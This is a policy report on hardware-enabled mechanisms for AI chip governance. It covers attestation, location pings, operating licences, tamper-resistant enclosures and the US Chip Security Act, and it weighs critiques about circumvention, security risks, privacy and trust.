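# Critiques and limitations of hardware-enabled mechanisms for AI chip governance

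## What are hardware-enabled mechanisms, and what are they supposed to do?

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a computer chip, its firmware (the low-level software that runs it) or its enclosure that report or restrict how or where people use the chip. Researchers and legislators have proposed them for the specialised chips that train and run large AI systems, especially those designed by the American company NVIDIA. The United States could use them to enforce its export controls, which have limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Governments could also use them one day to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Critics argue that owners can defeat the mechanisms, that the mechanisms endanger or alienate the chips' users, and that they would arrive too late or detect or prevent too little. The proposals differ enough that an objection that rules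 out one may barely apply to another.

### Why regulators look to chips

A trained AI model is a file, so anyone who obtains it can copy it at almost no cost and send it anywhere. Chips are harder to hide because factories produce them in countable numbers, they have to be shipped, and the largest training runs need many thousands of them in buildings that draw a lot of power.

Few firms can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, argues in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that because a small number of allied countries control the whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips, only those countries would have to agree for every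 such chip to carry a mechanism.

Ordinary export controls depend on paperwork and investigators, and chips get past them. CSIS cites analysts' estimates that more than a million of NVIDIA's deliberately downgraded chips reached China through grey markets after October 2022. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with the company's chips into China. Without new technology, the remedy is to ban more sales to more countries, which loses American firms business and annoys friendly governments. Supporters of hardware-enabled mechanisms hope to replace some of those broad bans with narrower rules that the chip helps to enforce.

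### How the main proposals work

**Attestation** is a signed message by which a chip proves its identity or state. The manufacturer places a secret key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key. To check a chip, a verifier sends it a random number, which the chip signs together with a summary of the firmware it is running. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that the signature came from that chip, and compares the summary with the firmware the chip should be running. Because the number is new each time, an owner cannot reuse an old response.

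Attestation can also cover the work a chip does. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor meant to protect data and code even from the machine's operator. It could record how much computation or which dataset a training run used, and the chip could sign the record. CNAS argues that a verifier could rely on this record without seeing the user's data. Parts of this are already in commercial use. Google, for example, checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

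**Ping-based location verification** uses response times to estimate where a chip is. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time limits how far the chip can be from the server. Using several servers in different places narrows the area where the chip could be, often enough to identify the country but never to a street address.

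An **operating licence** goes beyond reporting. It is a renewable digital permission without which a chip stops working or slows down. The closest everyday comparison is the product key that unlocks commercial software. In the design CNAS sketched, a security module on the chip checks for a current licence key from the manufacturer or a regulator, and blocks the chip if it finds none. The same module could refuse outdated firmware, which would force owners to install security fixes.

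**Limits on linking** are meant to keep smugglers from combining chips to train a leading model, which requires thousands of chips that exchange data at very high speed. A chip could be built to connect quickly only to a fixed group of partner chips and slowly to everything else. Its owner could still run modest workloads, but would struggle to assemble a supercomputer from many small purchases.

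A **flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG)** would put an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and add a processor that checks the chip's use against rules the parties can update. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed it in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024) as a tool for international AI governance.

### Who proposed them, and what the proponents conceded

Most of these ideas took their present shape in 2024. The CNAS report, published in January, argued for attestation and operating licences on data-centre chips. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues, examined a licensing scheme and a limit on linking chips together. Its subtitle (reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*) concerns technical ways to exempt chips from two export-control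 classifications, which would allow chips with the mechanism to be exported to places where other chips could not. CNAS similarly proposed that the Commerce Department promise chip companies access to export markets if they built specified security features.

CNAS (2024) returned to the subject in a December primer that presented the mechanisms as preferable to intrusive surveillance. It argued that, without export controls, such surveillance could be needed to keep advanced AI from malicious users, and that this would harm both competitiveness and democratic values.

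None of these proponents presented the technology as ready. CNAS stated that commercial security features do not usually withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, and that the mechanisms are useful only if they work against people trying to get around them. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of technical effort to reach that level of security. Even then, governments would need a way to track who owns each chip and, where required, physical inspections.

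Interference with a tamper-evident device leaves detectable traces, while interference with a tamper-proof device cannot succeed. Tamper-evidence is easier to achieve, but inspectors have to check for the traces. CNAS therefore suggested a staged rollout, starting with licences through firmware updates, then tamper-evident hardware in places that inspectors can visit, and finally full tamper-proofing in later generations of chips. It also recommended a public prize for anyone who finds security holes in today's AI chips.

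RAND's expert workshop considered four options and found that simpler, narrower mechanisms may be more practical than elaborate ones. Lennart Heim, a co-author of the RAND working paper, described the limitations in a separate essay the same year. Much of the later criticism about tampering and delay therefore began as caveats in the proposals themselves, and the disagreement is largely about how much those caveats matter.

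### Detecting, disabling and verifying

Arguments about these mechanisms often go wrong because the two sides have different purposes in mind. A regulator may want to detect smuggling, disable a chip that has reached an unauthorized user, or verify that a rival state is keeping an agreement, and each purpose places different requirements on the chip.

Location verification is well suited to detecting smuggling, that is, learning that a chip has left the place where its buyer promised to keep it. It can be useful without being perfect, because a regulator who learns of most diversions (movements of exported chips to a place or user that the rules forbid) is far better off than one who learns of a few. If an owner disconnects the chip from the network, its failure to reply is itself a reason to send an inspector. However, detection does not stop a diverted chip from running.

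Operating licences are meant to disable chips. A smuggled chip whose licence lapses loses its value even if nobody ever finds it. But the issuer needs some other source of information to know which licences to withhold, including in the cases CNAS had in mind, where an owner turns out to have acquired the chip in breach of export rules or refuses a legally required check. A limit on linking chips together makes a stock of smuggled chips less useful for training a large model, without detecting or disabling any of them.

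Verifying an agreement is much harder. If two rival states agree to train no model above a certain size, location verification can show that a chip is in Shanghai or Texas but not what it is computing, so it contributes little beyond an inventory. The parties need reports about the computation itself, such as how much computing power a training run used and how the cluster was configured. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) examines both, among other properties. The parties also have to believe the reports. A Chinese official has little reason to trust a signature whose key an American company installed, and the same holds in reverse.

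How strong a mechanism must be also depends on its purpose. A short memo on flexHEG, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), ties effective rules to an assurance that "no credible efforts would be able to flout such rules". Smuggling detection can tolerate some evasion, but under that standard one successful secret project could undo a treaty. Supporters accept this difficulty because they see few alternatives. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, an appeal for research proposals, compares the problem with nuclear non-proliferation and argues that states will struggle to reach agreements on AI that they cannot check.

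### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to write these mechanisms into law addresses only smuggling. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced a companion bill. The original text required advanced chips to have location verification mechanisms before export, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*Chip Security Act 2025*). Like other proponents, the drafters expected better detection of smuggling to allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries, according to the copy published by the House Select Committee on China.

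The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, a tally that The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records. On 28 June Huizenga offered a further revision, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to a larger bill. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism" is far wider than the definition of a hardware-enabled mechanism. The Secretary of Commerce could accept any of the following:

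- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved location;
- periodic statements from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity the Secretary considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- other methods, or combinations of methods, that show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

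The company statements that the bill calls "attestations" are declarations by people and involve no cryptographic key. An American company that makes one must certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The Secretary could therefore satisfy the Act with auditors and signed declarations, without requiring any new chip features. Location pings are one of the permitted methods, so objections to them apply to the Act as a whole only if the Commerce Department chooses that method.

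The June text also lists measures that it does not direct the Secretary to require. These include a kill switch (a feature that lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely), geofencing (which ties a device's operation to a permitted area), mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, and location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. The bill is therefore not a kill-switch mandate. But this wording is weaker than a ban, and another clause leaves the Secretary's existing enforcement powers unchanged.

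Successive drafts of the Chip Security Act have given the government more time and more discretion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer who says they have no legal experience, quotes the March version and compares its deadlines with those in the May 2025 version. The table also includes the June text.

| Duty | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
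| Security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year; reporting duty mandatory | Within one year; reporting duty optional |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

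If the bill became law in December 2026 on the later timetable, exporters might not have to use even a basic mechanism until December 2027, or stronger ones until about the end of 2030. These are the latest dates, and the Commerce Department could act sooner. The June text also loosened the Secretary's central duty, from requiring reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable" in the March text to requiring it only as far as the Secretary's own recommendations to Congress. A waiver is also available if the Secretary finds that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and meets several other conditions.

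Rehman's simpler objection to the audits is that the bill calls for "periodic" visits without requiring them to be unannounced, so an owner with something to hide could move the chips before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, but the Commerce Department could address it by requiring surprise visits in its rules. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the extra work of administering the rules would require ten full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, and cost $12 million through 2031.

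The Act is not yet law. In July 2026, reports said that senators would fold it and two other bills on chip exports into the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the plan. The three bills were still under consideration in mid-November, when Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described pings as the toughest of the permitted options. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported the next day that Scott's approval was the last that the measures needed to be added to the defence bill. Congressional leaders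 had not yet released the final text, so it was unclear which of the drafts' deadlines and exceptions would survive.

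## Can the chip's owner defeat the mechanism?

Most computer security protects a device's owner from outsiders. A hardware-enabled mechanism has to withstand attacks by the owner, who has physical access to the chip, may have a state's laboratories and budget, and can keep trying for as long as the chip is worth using. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which grew out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, argues that existing protections should be retested for this reason. Many of the parts a mechanism would need are already on the market, but engineers designed them for other threats. Attackers would also try much harder to break them if doing so brought a military or economic advantage.

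NVIDIA's Confidential Computing feature uses a trusted execution environment, which makes it an obvious basis for attestation on today's AI chips. However, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that NVIDIA does not claim that the feature withstands sophisticated physical tampering. Attacks that leave the hardware intact are also a concern. SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment for ordinary processors, has had one vulnerability after another, and Ansari (2026) calls this history cautionary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

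### Attestation depends on a secret

A valid attestation proves that its signer has the chip's secret key, so it is evidence about the chip only if nobody has copied the key. If an owner extracted the key, another device could impersonate the chip. It could report approved firmware while the real chip ran something else, or reply to landmark servers from a permitted country while the chip operated in a forbidden one. The random number in each challenge would not prevent this, because the owner could sign each new number with the stolen key.

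The known weaknesses fall into a few classes:

- Flaws in firmware, or in the logic that checks licences, can let an owner get round a rule without touching the hardware.
- Side channels, such as a chip's power use, can leak information about the secrets it is processing.
- Faults that an attacker induces in a running chip can make a security check give the wrong result.
- Laboratory instruments for diagnosing faulty chips can also read or alter a working chip's circuits.
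- An insider in the supply chain can plant a weakness before the chip reaches its buyer.

Attacks on the mechanism differ in how many chips one success can affect. A firmware flaw may expose every chip of the same model until the manufacturer fixes it. A key extracted from one chip in a laboratory works only for that chip, provided that each chip has its own key.

### What a timed reply can establish

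Suppose the key is safe. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond and have to go out and back, so a chip that replies in *t* milliseconds is at most 100*t* km from the landmark server.

If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur in 8 ms, it is at most 800 km away. No part of China is that close, so the chip can't be there. If a chip replies to a server in Hanoi in 4 ms, it is at most 400 km away, so it could be in the Chinese city of Nanning, which is about 320 km from Hanoi. The border is even closer, so a server in Hanoi could rule out China only if the chip replied in little more than a millisecond.

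Real connections are slower than this because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applied the method to measured network times. A signal from Tokyo took 4.665 ms to reach Osaka one way, which put the sender within 933 km of Osaka and ruled out China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 ms, which gave a limit of 4,848 km, more than three times the real distance. The regulator would learn only that the second sender might be in China, and an honest owner with a poor connection can get the same result. IAPS found that traffic between Seoul and Shanghai took slightly longer on average than traffic between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

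An owner can delay a chip's reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. Nanning is roughly 2,300 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there needs at least 23 ms to answer the Malaysian server through fibre. Its owner can increase that to 30 or 50 ms but cannot reduce it to 8 ms. Delays are more useful against a system that estimates the chip's position from response times. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delays moved such an estimate by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Regulators looking for smuggled chips can avoid this problem by using response times only to calculate the chip's maximum possible distance.

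Speeding up a reply is the more serious threat. Private lines can be faster than the public internet, which would mislead a regulator who calibrated the system to ordinary traffic. Such lines cannot beat a limit based on the speed of light in fibre, although a radio or satellite link conceivably could. A cautious regulator can instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which nothing can exceed. The Kuala Lumpur reply would then put the chip within 1,200 km and still rule out China. But more legitimate chips would fail this stricter test. After some experimentation with real response times, IAPS guessed that it might fail to clear them more than half the time.

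A missing reply does not by itself show where a chip is. The chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off, in a warehouse, or in a data centre that its operator keeps off the internet for security. The landmark server may also have failed. Someone has to follow up missing replies, because otherwise an owner can defeat the whole system by unplugging the chip.

### Identifying a chip without its key

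These calculations locate the device that signed the reply, which is the chip only if the key is still secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) try to avoid relying on a secret key by identifying a chip from the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip NVIDIA sells for AI.) Before sale, the manufacturer would record how each chip responds to a set of test programs. Later, a landmark server would send the chip one of those tests, time the response, and check that it matches the record.

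One test makes the many processing units on a GPU race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. The order varies from chip to chip. It also depends on a seed, a starting number chosen by the server, so an owner cannot store one response and send it again.

Tee and Happel rented 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs through a cloud service and ran the test on each GPU with two seeds, ten times per seed. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run matched the correct chip 98.8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5). When they took the better match from a pair of runs, accuracy rose to 100 percent (98.5 to 100). In a further check on eight GPUs, 16 seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

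This is good evidence that the differences exist and that software alone can measure them. But telling millions of chips apart is far harder than telling 24 apart, and the narrow confidence intervals do not show that the method would work at that scale, because every run came from the same 24 chips. The test always chose the closest match among registered chips, so it did not measure how often an unregistered chip would pass as a registered one. Tee and Happel say they still need to find out whether fingerprints survive ageing, transport and temperature changes.

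No one tried to cheat, either. The method fails if an owner can simulate the chip or compute its response faster than expected. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, while location checks depend on single milliseconds. An owner who made the test run 1 percent faster would save 29 ms, enough to hide about 2,900 km of distance. Fingerprints may therefore become a useful second check on a chip's identity well before they can replace keys in a timed location test.

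### Sealing the chip in

FlexHEG is meant to protect the key and everything around it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with three main elements.

The enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and an extra processor. Sensors monitor it for attempts to open it. One option is a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical properties change when damaged. If the sensors detect an intrusion, the system wipes the secret keys so the chip can no longer sign anything. It can also disable the chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers keep this system separate from the extra processor so nobody can set it off remotely.

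The extra processor, called the **guarantee processor**, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can inspect the data and instructions going in and out, and it encrypts and signs what leaves. For example, the guarantee processors in a data centre could add up the computation that went into a model and sign a statement that the total was below an agreed limit, without revealing the model or the exact figure. The design would be open source so that rival states could examine it.

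The rules can change as AI develops, but a new rule takes effect only if the designated parties sign it. Those parties could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. An owner might refuse to install a stricter rule, so the guarantee processor could block any chip that goes too long, perhaps three months, without an update. Some users may want a basic set of rules that nobody can revoke, so they can always use their chips for something. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could fix a security flaw in that basic set without the users' cooperation.

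Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but they concede that early versions "may need to compromise on security and the sophistication of supported rules". The researcher David Dalrymple originally proposed a device so secure that it would need no inspections, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues concluded that nobody could justify trusting a technology that much before it was widely used. Early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, which would require a register of owners and locations.

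The best evidence about enclosures comes from commercial devices that protect cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four of these devices, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM model had been broken. Petrie and Aarne still judged that states can probably compromise the best current enclosures. They could not estimate how much each additional device would cost an attacker, which may matter more. If each enclosure takes a specialist team weeks to defeat, a state could defeat a handful but would struggle to do so for the thousands of chips it needs for a large training run.

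### Open problems in anti-tamper hardware

The workshop paper defines "tamper-proof" as protection that no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to overcome, so hardware that is tamper-proof against a smuggler may not be tamper-proof against an intelligence agency. The paper also lists several problems that engineers have yet to solve for AI chips.

Heat makes AI chips harder to protect from tampering. Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other small chips that use very little power. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, and NVIDIA's B200 can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A protective enclosure has to let that heat out, through air or liquid cooling, without giving an attacker a way in.

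Sensors also need power. If they stop working when someone unplugs the chip, an attacker can wait until then to tamper with it. The workshop paper suggests batteries, or a continuous power supply even during shipping. Another option is to derive the chip's key from the physical properties of the enclosure, so that damaging the enclosure destroys the key even with the power off. But Petrie and Aarne note that generating such a key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless powered sensors are also running.

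Existing security components also need testing against attacks by the chips' owners. This will be difficult without help from the companies that design AI chips. Even if every component passes, an attacker may find a weakness in the connections between them, so researchers have to test the system as a whole.

Wider trends help both attackers and defenders. Equipment for examining and altering chips is getting cheaper, and techniques for extracting secrets are improving. Chips are also becoming more complicated, which makes it harder for an attacker to find a particular circuit but also harder for an inspector to find something an attacker has hidden. Frequent replacement helps the defender, because an attacker may have only two or three years to break one generation of chips before the next arrives with fixes.

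### Is it enough to detect tampering?

Ansari argues that critics who demand tamper-proof chips are setting the wrong standard, because different owners call for different levels of protection.

Commercial firms that want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Existing techniques can in principle stop them, including secure boot, which makes a chip refuse firmware that its manufacturer has not signed. Well-resourced groups outside government could also attack some chips physically, using equipment that anyone can buy. Ansari doubts that every proposal accounts for physical attacks. One design for operating licences would scatter thousands of tiny security blocks across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ansari argues that experience with smart cards and payment terminals suggests this is too few to include proper defences.

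States can take chips apart in specialised laboratories, and Ansari does not expect any hardware to stop them. But doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive even for a state. A mechanism therefore has to make circumvention more expensive than compliance for firms and non-state groups, and ensure that circumvention by states leaves evidence. Ansari compares this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses accounting, surveillance and inspections to make diversion of nuclear material likely to be detected, though still possible.

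This is a good answer to the claim that a mechanism is worthless if a state can break one chip. It is weaker where an attacker can compromise many chips at once. Ansari acknowledges that a weakness planted during design or manufacturing could spread to an entire production run. If many chips depend on the same secret, one leak may be enough to compromise them all. Limits on linking chips are also more fragile than Ansari's argument suggests. According to the workshop paper, a few compromised devices might be able to connect clusters that are supposed to stay separate.

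Tamper-evidence is also of little use where inspectors cannot go. They can visit a data centre in Malaysia to check whether the chips are still there and whether the owner has opened them, but they cannot visit a smuggler's customer in China, so a broken seal there would make no difference. Even where inspectors have access, tamper-evidence deters only owners who care about getting caught. Detection is not certain either. Attackers could reportedly defeat some Cold War seals, though Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to do this to a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

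How much tamper protection a chip needs depends on what the mechanism does. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evidence sufficient for verifying what an owner has done with a chip. If the chip has to enforce a rule in the future, as an operating licence does, they argue that the enclosure must disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the rule. Otherwise, an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break the seal and keep using the chip.

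Most plans for international agreements do not rely on the chip alone. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight plans and found that seven included on-site inspectors, while only four included on-chip verification mechanisms. They propose gathering AI chips into monitored facilities and combining on-chip mechanisms with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, separate measurements of power use and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. An owner would have to falsify several independent records consistently to deceive that system. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off, or shut down the whole facility. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough, but they assess only technical feasibility and set aside questions of sovereignty, and a state that expels the inspectors can turn the power back on.

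## Do the mechanisms endanger users or destroy trust in the chips?

Designers of anti-tamper hardware treat the chip's owner as the attacker. Owners, in turn, worry that a government could require a component they cannot remove and then use it against them, or that a criminal could break into the component and do the same. Either worry could lead customers to choose other suppliers, even if no attack ever happened.

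### NVIDIA's case against built-in controls

The best-known version of this objection is NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which the company published in August 2025. A backdoor is a way into a device that its owner does not know of or has not agreed to. NVIDIA denies that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches, and argues that they never should. The argument has four premises:

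- Whoever operates a built-in control has power over every chip that carries it, so an attacker who captures the control gains the same power. NVIDIA calls this a single point of failure and contrasts it with layered security, in which no one flaw can bring down a system.
- A kill switch wired into a chip would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control". The implication is that nobody could repair it as they would repair software.
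- The US government tried something similar in the 1990s with the Clipper Chip, and it failed.
- Optional software that the user controls is acceptable, including diagnostics, performance monitoring and the features that find a lost phone.

The single-point premise applies most strongly to remote disabling, though the danger depends on the design. If chips obey a shutdown command, a thief who steals the issuer's signing key could disable all of them at once. If they instead stop when their operating licences expire, the stolen key could only unlock chips. To disable the chips, an attacker would have to keep the issuer offline until the licences expired. Owners who could renew 30 days early would be safe from any outage shorter than that. But they would still depend on the issuer's goodwill, which is the point of NVIDIA's comparison with a car dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking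 brake.

The premise about permanence applies to features fixed in the circuits, such as a hardwired limit on linking chips together. Such a limit has no remote control for an attacker to capture, but an owner with a legitimate need for a bigger cluster cannot remove it. Licences that run in firmware are easier to repair. NVIDIA's own example of good practice, the response to the Spectre and Meltdown vulnerabilities, weakens the premise a little, because those were flaws in processor hardware and companies reduced the danger with software and firmware updates, which sometimes slowed the processors.

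Both premises mostly do not apply to location checks. These can run in software, and a server that times a reply cannot switch off the chip. Supporters of the Chip Security Act emphasize this. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that a chip would keep working normally even after someone moved it. The bill does not require kill switches, but the Fund overstates its case by claiming that the bill forbids them.

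The Fund also describes location software as "controlled by the chip's owner", which matches NVIDIA's fourth premise. This is harder to reconcile with the bill's purpose, because an owner who fully controls the software can turn it off, and a smuggler would. The check works only if turning it off has consequences, and in that case it is no longer optional in NVIDIA's sense.

### How close is the Clipper Chip?

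The National Security Agency introduced the Clipper Chip in 1993 to encrypt communications. Government agencies would hold copies of the keys so that law enforcement could decrypt messages. Privacy advocates and security experts objected, and the government abandoned the programme.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund rejects the comparison with Clipper because location software would need no new hardware, would not read anyone's data and would not rely on secret algorithms. A thief could have used Clipper's central store of keys to read private messages, whereas a stolen record of ping times would reveal roughly where some chips are. The comparison is closer for a mechanism that inspects workloads or depends on a central authority for permission to run.

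In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that Clipper users could forge the data the government needed to find their keys, and so keep the encryption while avoiding the surveillance. This flaw did most to discredit Clipper, but it also differs from the one NVIDIA warns about, because it let owners defeat the mechanism. Clipper does show that customers may reject a product because a government has required access to it, whether or not anyone has abused that access. Location checks could provoke the same reaction.

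### Would location checks open new ways into the chip?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues in Mark Dalton's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that even location checks would weaken security. The paper identifies two new attack surfaces, or places where an attacker could try to get in. One is the trusted execution environment, which would sign the chip's replies. The other is the worldwide network of landmark servers, which might number between 39 and 500.

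Dalton worries that adding a network connection to the chip's trusted execution environment would defeat its purpose. This would be a serious objection if location checks needed such a connection, but the chip only has to sign a random number. Software on the host computer can use an ordinary internet connection to receive the number from the landmark server, pass it to the chip and send back the signature. The chip needs no network address, and the signing key never leaves the chip.

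NVIDIA's attestation service already works much like this. According to NVIDIA, a program on the host computer collects signed measurements from the chip and sends them to the company's servers for checking. The program's documentation also lists an address for a "nonce", the random number in a challenge. A location check would add timing to this exchange.

Some risk remains. R Street draws on a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which compared three places to put the signing function. Software was the cheapest and least secure, while new hardware was the most secure but could not cover chips already in use. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise. Any new firmware that handles messages from outside could contain a bug, and a bug next to protected data is more serious than one in ordinary software. Designers may also be tempted to connect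 the chip more directly to the network, because each millisecond that the host computer adds to the round trip loosens the distance limit by 100 km.

The landmark servers are a more convincing target. An attacker who controlled one could send malicious messages to the host software of many data centres, or collect a list of their network addresses. R Street also warns that attackers could flood the servers with traffic or delay the signals. This could make honest owners' chips seem to be missing or too far away, and an attacker might do it to cause trouble for a competitor. If the scheme only reports locations, somebody would have to investigate the false alarms. If a chip needed a successful location check to renew its operating licence, the same attack could shut down data centres, which is a strong reason to keep location checks separate from licensing.

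CSIS notes that the version of the Chip Security Act it examined would require the Secretary of Commerce to ensure that the mechanisms introduce no exploitable vulnerabilities. This is sensible, but nobody can guarantee that there are no bugs. Independent testing and published code would give customers better reason for confidence.

### What would others learn about a chip's user?

The privacy cost varies greatly with the kind of report a chip sends.

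| Report | What it reveals | What it leaves out | Likely recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location ping | The chip's identity, the network address of its host and its greatest possible distance from the server | What the chip is computing, and for whom | The landmark server's operator; the regulator, if something looks wrong |
| Usage log | Power use, temperature and how busy the chip is over time | The user's data, code and model | The chip's operator and the company running the monitoring service |
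| Workload report | Facts about the computation, such as its size or the dataset used | Anything the parties have agreed to keep private | Inspectors or other parties to an agreement |

A single ping reveals little. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it would locate a chip to within about 50 miles, and expects exporters to keep the data to themselves unless they find credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A long series of pings linked to sales records would reveal more, including when a company brought new chips online and which region it moved them to. Even so, the regulator might not learn what it most wants to know, which is who is using a chip and for what. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that a chip in Singapore might belong to Google's cloud, or to a Chinese shell company that is training a model.

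Usage logs can be more sensitive than locations. A sustained rise in power use across thousands of chips may show a competitor when a large training run began and how long it lasted. Many operators already accept this kind of monitoring because it helps them find faulty equipment. NVIDIA (2026) supplies monitoring software that records processor, memory, disk and network use as well as the state of the chips. The Fund argues that companies that collect so much data have little cause to object to a location check. That is a fair reply to NVIDIA, but it doesn't answer its customers, who may be willing to share data for maintenance but not for law enforcement.

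Workload reports raise a different problem, because the mechanism may have to inspect much more than it reports to a verifier. FlexHEG's guarantee processors might disclose only that a training run stayed below a limit, but they would have access to the data and instructions passing in and out of the chips. An attacker who compromised them could see far more than any verifier. CNAS is right that well-designed mechanisms can preserve privacy, but here privacy depends on the security of the device as well as on what the report discloses.

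For customers outside the United States, where the data goes may matter more than how much is sent. TechNet, an American industry group, objects that the Chip Security Act would create uncertainty about data sovereignty, meaning a country's authority over data held or produced there. A Malaysian data centre that reports to an American company cannot rule out that the American government will demand the records. Storing the records in the customer's country, or letting a local auditor confirm locations, would partly address this concern.

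### The H20 episode

The first large test of whether talk of such mechanisms could damage trust came in China and involved the H20, a downgraded chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that China's Ministry of State Security then warned, on 21 July, that foreign manufacturers might have planted backdoors in chips. The ministry suggested that people in key confidential positions use Chinese chips. Days later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting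 documents.

The regulator gave two grounds: American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking features, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that tracking and remote-shutdown technology for NVIDIA's chips was already mature. NVIDIA replied that evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

Neither ground is evidence of a backdoor in the H20. The bill had not become law, and a technology can be mature without being present in a particular chip. The notice mentioned serious security problems but described no hidden function or test that had found one. If the regulator found a backdoor later, it does not appear to have published the finding. NVIDIA's denial does not prove that the chip had no backdoor, because outsiders cannot inspect the full design and the company had sales to protect. But the lack of published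 evidence counts more against the regulator, which made the accusation and had the chips available to test.

China also had reasons to discourage purchases regardless of what the chips contained. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese scepticism about the H20 grew after American officials called it a fourth-ranked chip and argued that selling it would slow the growth of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. A security warning helps Huawei win customers. China had set a precedent in 2023, when the American memory-chip maker Micron failed a Chinese security review after less than two months. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became cautious.

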